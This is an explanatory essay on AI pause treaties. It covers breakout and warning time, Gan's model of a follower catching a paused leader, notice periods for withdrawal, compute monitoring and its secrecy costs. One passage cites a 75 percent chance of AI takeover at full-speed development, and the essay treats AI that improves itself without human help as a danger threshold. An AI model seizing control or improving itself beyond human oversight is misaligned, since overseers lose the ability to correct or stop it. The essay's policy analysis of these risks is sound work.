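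The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, relies on deterrence instead. Countries keep their chips running under "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each can destroy a rival's data centres if that rival breaks out. This threat can work even when breakout time is short, but only if the other side notices the breakout before the training run ends.

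## Models of warning time in an agreement to pause AI

Governments can tolerate a short breakout time if they would detect and stop a violation before it succeeded. The time they have to do this is the response window. American negotiators wanted about a year for Iran. For AI, proposals from 2025 and 2026 range from four months to three years, partly because they measure the window between different events.

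*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives the most detailed calculation of warning time. It models two rival countries that have agreed to stop improving their best AI systems, and works out how long one would have to respond if the other secretly resumed. This time shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply, because they keep acquiring chips.

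### How a follower catches a paused leader

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. When the pause begins, the leader's AI systems can already automate the software engineering in AI research. Both countries continue safety research. The follower then secretly resumes work on more capable systems while the leader stays paused.

The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning ideas that spread to it from the leader. In the simplest version of the model, its monthly progress is a + δ·G, and the time it needs to catch up is:

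T = ln(1 + δ·G / a) / δ

G is the gap between the two countries at the start, a is the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month.

Suppose a follower starts six months, or 100 points, behind the leader and takes 12 months to catch up. It must at first gain about 3.4 points a month from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. At that combined speed it would catch up in six months, but the leader has stopped producing new ideas, so the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. When 50 points remain, it gains only 10 a month, and near the end it gains little more than the 3.4 from its own research.

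Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year, and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. If the follower waits one year before cheating, its own research starts at about 7 points a month, and if it waits two years, at about 14. Diffusion adds the same as before, because the gap has not changed. The simple formula gives catch-up times of 8.2 and 5.1 months. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up during the catch-up, gives 8.6 and 5.7.

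The gap between the two countries' best models would stay the same throughout the pause. Similarly, if the 2015 deal had let Iran keep installing idle centrifuges, its uranium stock would have stayed the same while its breakout time fell.

### How the model reaches month 18.9

The leader's response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Gan sets the restart time to zero in the main example. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a violation would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it, when the follower could overtake the leader in 8.6 months.

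Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. The answer depends on how much each country values each outcome.

| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

Gan derives these values from several assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops AI and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

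A country that cheats and gets away with it gains 0.7 compared with pausing. If the other side catches it in time and resumes development, the cheating country loses 1.5. Cheating is therefore worse than pausing, on average, once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent.

The agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, a country that spends 1.5 would discover a violation after 18 months on average. It would have a 32 percent chance of discovering the violation within 6.9 months, so the response window must be at least that long to deter cheating. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

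The pause may not be safe even before that date. A country that cheats despite a 32 percent chance of detection succeeds 68 percent of the time. Reducing that success rate to 10 percent, even at the start of the pause, would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would buy. The two countries might also race from the start, because if each expects the other to cheat, neither gains by holding back.

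### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader's own secret advance also gets faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
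| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

The planned pause lasts 36 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains worthwhile until month 31.8. By then, too little of the pause is left for the follower to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

Matched safety research makes cooperation less dangerous. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, it cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10 percent chance in the example raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting, and each country is willing to spend more on monitoring. Inspectors would also have to verify the safety research, so the benefit depends on verification not costing too much.

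Starting from the same six-month lag, a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries could begin an agreement, but by Gan's formula it would stop being worthwhile after about five months.

The window shrinks only because compute grows. If both countries froze their stock of chips, the follower's catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets its council limit chip production to replacements, which could largely keep the window in Gan's model from shrinking.

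The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario lets compute keep growing. According to *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work on the scenario, Tom Davidson calls the accumulated compute "dry tinder" because developers could quickly redirect it to research if the agreement failed. In reply, the AI Futures Project says it prefers open projects to advance by adding compute, because a secret project can copy better algorithms but not chips. It worries more about a small secret project, while Gan's model is about a government with a large lawful stock of chips.

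### Assumptions behind the dates

Gan did not measure any of these inputs. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by AI Futures Project in August 2026, estimated that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. From these estimates, Gan took a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, then calculated how much diffusion would make both true.

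In the full model, diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The simple formula gives 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead. Gan also assumed the growth of compute and its effect on research, and chose the value of each outcome and the price of monitoring without evidence.

The result also depends on the assumed risk of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project used a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed as an example. When Gan replaced the lower risks in the game with ones based on this figure, racing became so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to cheating. Its threat to restart became believable only after six months of safety research, and cooperation was worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a 25 percent risk, cooperation was worthwhile for just the first few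 days.

Month 18.9 is therefore the result of a worked example, not a forecast. Gan finds more generally that a visible lead gives less and less warning as idle compute accumulates. This finding assumes only that the compute a cheating country could turn to research keeps growing.

### How much notice a departing country should give

A country may also end its restraint openly by withdrawing from the agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how much notice a withdrawing country should have to give. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap training compute, and that some countries outside the agreement could still develop advanced AI.

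Finke imagines that one of these outsiders obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre. A member that fears being overtaken must be free to resume training before the outsider is ready. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, about the time xAI needed in Memphis. The shortest construction time planned for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. Finke chose the shorter figure and recommends four months' notice, though most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study require longer notice.

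This leaves no time to discover the construction. If the outsider builds at record speed and the member takes a month to notice and decide, the outsider can start training a month before the member. If construction takes a year, the member can wait eight months before giving notice. The other members would prefer a longer notice period because it also gives them more warning before a rival resumes training. A departing country with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations about a month after its notice expires.

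Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could realistically catch up. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration that a country can leave with 12 months' notice. During that year, the country must help inspectors make sure it cannot build dangerous AI afterwards. It must move its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to places the council approves or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it remains subject to "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These can include cyberattacks, seizure of its chips and military strikes.

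A government that leaves the agreement to train larger models has good reason to keep its chips, but refusing to give them up would alert the other members long before the year was over. Having a large cluster outside the agreement would be a danger signal, as owning a national enrichment plant would have been under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

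### Setting the limit by breakout time

A proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026 reverses the usual order: it would first choose a breakout time and then set the limit on AI models to match. Developers could keep only models from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The proposal defines these as an AI's ability to improve itself without human help or to help people carry out biological attacks.

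The proposal's target for warning time is modeled on the 2015 Iran deal but has a larger margin, because AI progress is harder to predict than enrichment. Each better model also helps researchers build the next one, so progress may be fastest near the end. The proposal favors a target of three years because, if the estimate turned out to be three times too high, one year of warning would remain, compared with four months under a one-year target.

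This target could require governments to destroy existing models. The author expected fully self-improving AI in one to two years at the current pace and suggested deleting some of the leading models of the time. Models that anyone could download were then six to eight months behind, and nobody can withdraw those. By the author's figures, going back to them would give a breakout time of roughly one and a half to two and a half years, so governments would probably also have to reduce the number of chips to meet the target. Developers would also rebuild the lost capabilities faster than they first developed them, because they would remember how.

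The limit would be adjustable. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority running the pause could order developers to delete their best permitted models and return to weaker ones. Governments might be less willing to sign an agreement whose limit could tighten suddenly.

The four proposals measure different periods.

| Proposal | Time allowed | What starts the clock | What ends it | Who must act |
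|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | 12 months at first, 5.7 after two years | the follower secretly resumes research | the follower reaches the leader's level | the leader detects the cheating and restarts |
| Finke | 4 months | a member gives notice, probably because an outsider is building | the member may train again | the member notices the outsider in time and other members prepare |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | a member gives notice | the member leaves without its large clusters | the member gives up its chips and inspectors certify this |
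| LessWrong proposal | 2 to 3 years | a developer goes beyond the permitted models | an AI has dangerous capabilities | the authority detects the work and governments stop it |

### Which capability ends the clock

Iran's breakout time was the time it would have needed to produce 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, but nobody can name an equivalent endpoint for AI. Gan avoids the problem by measuring only when the follower passes the paused leader, which requires assuming that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader reaches the model's final level first, in month 39.6. Gan acknowledges that the follower's breakout achieves nothing if only the first to reach that level gains control.

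The LessWrong proposal names the capabilities it considers dangerous but offers no way to measure how far a given model is from them. Forecasts vary widely even for a single stretch of progress, such as the time from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. In the published forecasts Gan cites for this stretch, the median estimates range from 9 to 18 months, and the 90th-percentile estimates range from about 4 to 15 years.

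Finke would postpone the decision and give the new organisation time to define what would make further development safe. Scher and colleagues would test models trained within their proposed limit and revise the limit if the models prove too capable. Both approaches let governments sign before they agree on a threshold, but neither includes an estimate of how long a breakout would take.

### Progress that inspectors cannot see

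Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect a better training method. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost far less to develop than leading American models. Its release surprised senior American officials, even though China's AI industry was already a high priority for American intelligence.

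An AI Frontiers article criticises a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for countries to deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. The article warns that a sudden advance could leave no time to recognise the danger. A false alarm could be just as harmful, for example if American officials attacked a national cloud service because they mistook its chip purchases for a secret AI project. The three accept that governments must learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services, and suggest that AI could eventually help with verification, but the article objects that such tools might arrive too late.

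Scher and colleagues propose monitoring AI researchers as well as chips. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Inspectors would interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but concede that a few people with ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

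In the *AI 2040* scenario, all AI research would be public. This would reduce the advantage a cheating country could keep from secret work, but everyone, including any project outside the agreement, would have the published improvements.

### What monitoring gives away

Governments may reject effective monitoring because it reveals too much. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that an inspector checking the size of a training run might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which data centres do military work. Better analysis increases this risk, because a rival can extract more secrets from the same records. A government that fears this will share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, so its rivals demand more access.

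In the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The two countries also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

Gan's cost of monitoring leaves out the loss of secrets. In the main example, if that loss raised the total cost by three-quarters, the two countries could not sustain even the first day of cooperation. The equipment may be cheap. *AI 2040*, as summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, estimates single-digit billions of dollars for the initial hardware and 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. If those estimates are right, the loss of secrets is probably a bigger obstacle than the price of the equipment.

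Daley proposes designing monitoring systems so that the inspected country can check what they collect, keep and pass on. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive methods at sensitive sites such as military data centres. No one has shown that such protections would withstand a determined government, and special treatment for military sites would make them attractive places to cheat.

### Whether detection would bring a response

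Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government that faces a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the council orders an inspection, the government must admit inspectors within 24 hours. In principle, this process could take place within two weeks, before a month-long training run was half finished. But the council's consensus rule would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own site.

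The draft lets each member take protective actions without waiting for the council, which reviews them afterwards. Scher and colleagues state this openly because they think a clear threat deters better than an implied one. They would restrict force to a last resort and forbid other members from retaliating. The ban on retaliation would be hard to rely on if the target were a data centre in China or the United States.

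Gan's leader responds more mildly, by resuming its own development. This avoids an attack on another nuclear power but restarts the race the agreement was meant to prevent. It also helps only if the leader can still use its lead. Daley warns that catching a violator after it has trained and copied a model provides "information, not a warning". Daley therefore wants monitoring during the training run, a rapid challenge procedure, and penalties that increase in steps. The threat in *AI 2040* to destroy a violator's data centres has the same weakness, because a copy of the model could survive elsewhere.

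### Data that would test the models

Researchers could test the diffusion assumption when a leading country or company slows down. By Gan's simple formula, a follower that keeps working should gain about 40 percent less each month once the gap has halved. Anthropic's six-week training delay is too short for this test, and other American companies have kept going. Researchers could also test the assumption when leading companies improve their security. If competitors' progress hardly slowed, those competitors were copying less than Gan assumes, and a follower might catch a paused leader in closer to six months than twelve.

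Trials in real data centres could measure how often and how quickly monitoring detects undeclared training jobs, and what it costs. Gan had to assume all three. One team would run undeclared jobs and another would try to find them, knowing only what treaty inspectors would know. Daley wants governments, companies and independent scientists to run such tests together and to record which secrets each method exposes. Scientists spent two decades on comparable work for the nuclear test-ban treaty, a pace Daley considers far too slow for AI.

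Finke's notice period requires only up-to-date construction records, because someone may soon build a data centre in less than four months. The two-to-three-year target requires a record of forecasts. Forecasters could estimate how long developers will take to get from a newly released model to a specified capability, and later check how often their estimates were too long.

It is much harder to measure the value governments place on winning or avoiding a race. Exercises with American and Chinese officials could at least show how long they take to agree on a response when the evidence of cheating is ambiguous. In Gan's main example, each of the first two months of delay in restarting makes cooperation end about four months sooner.
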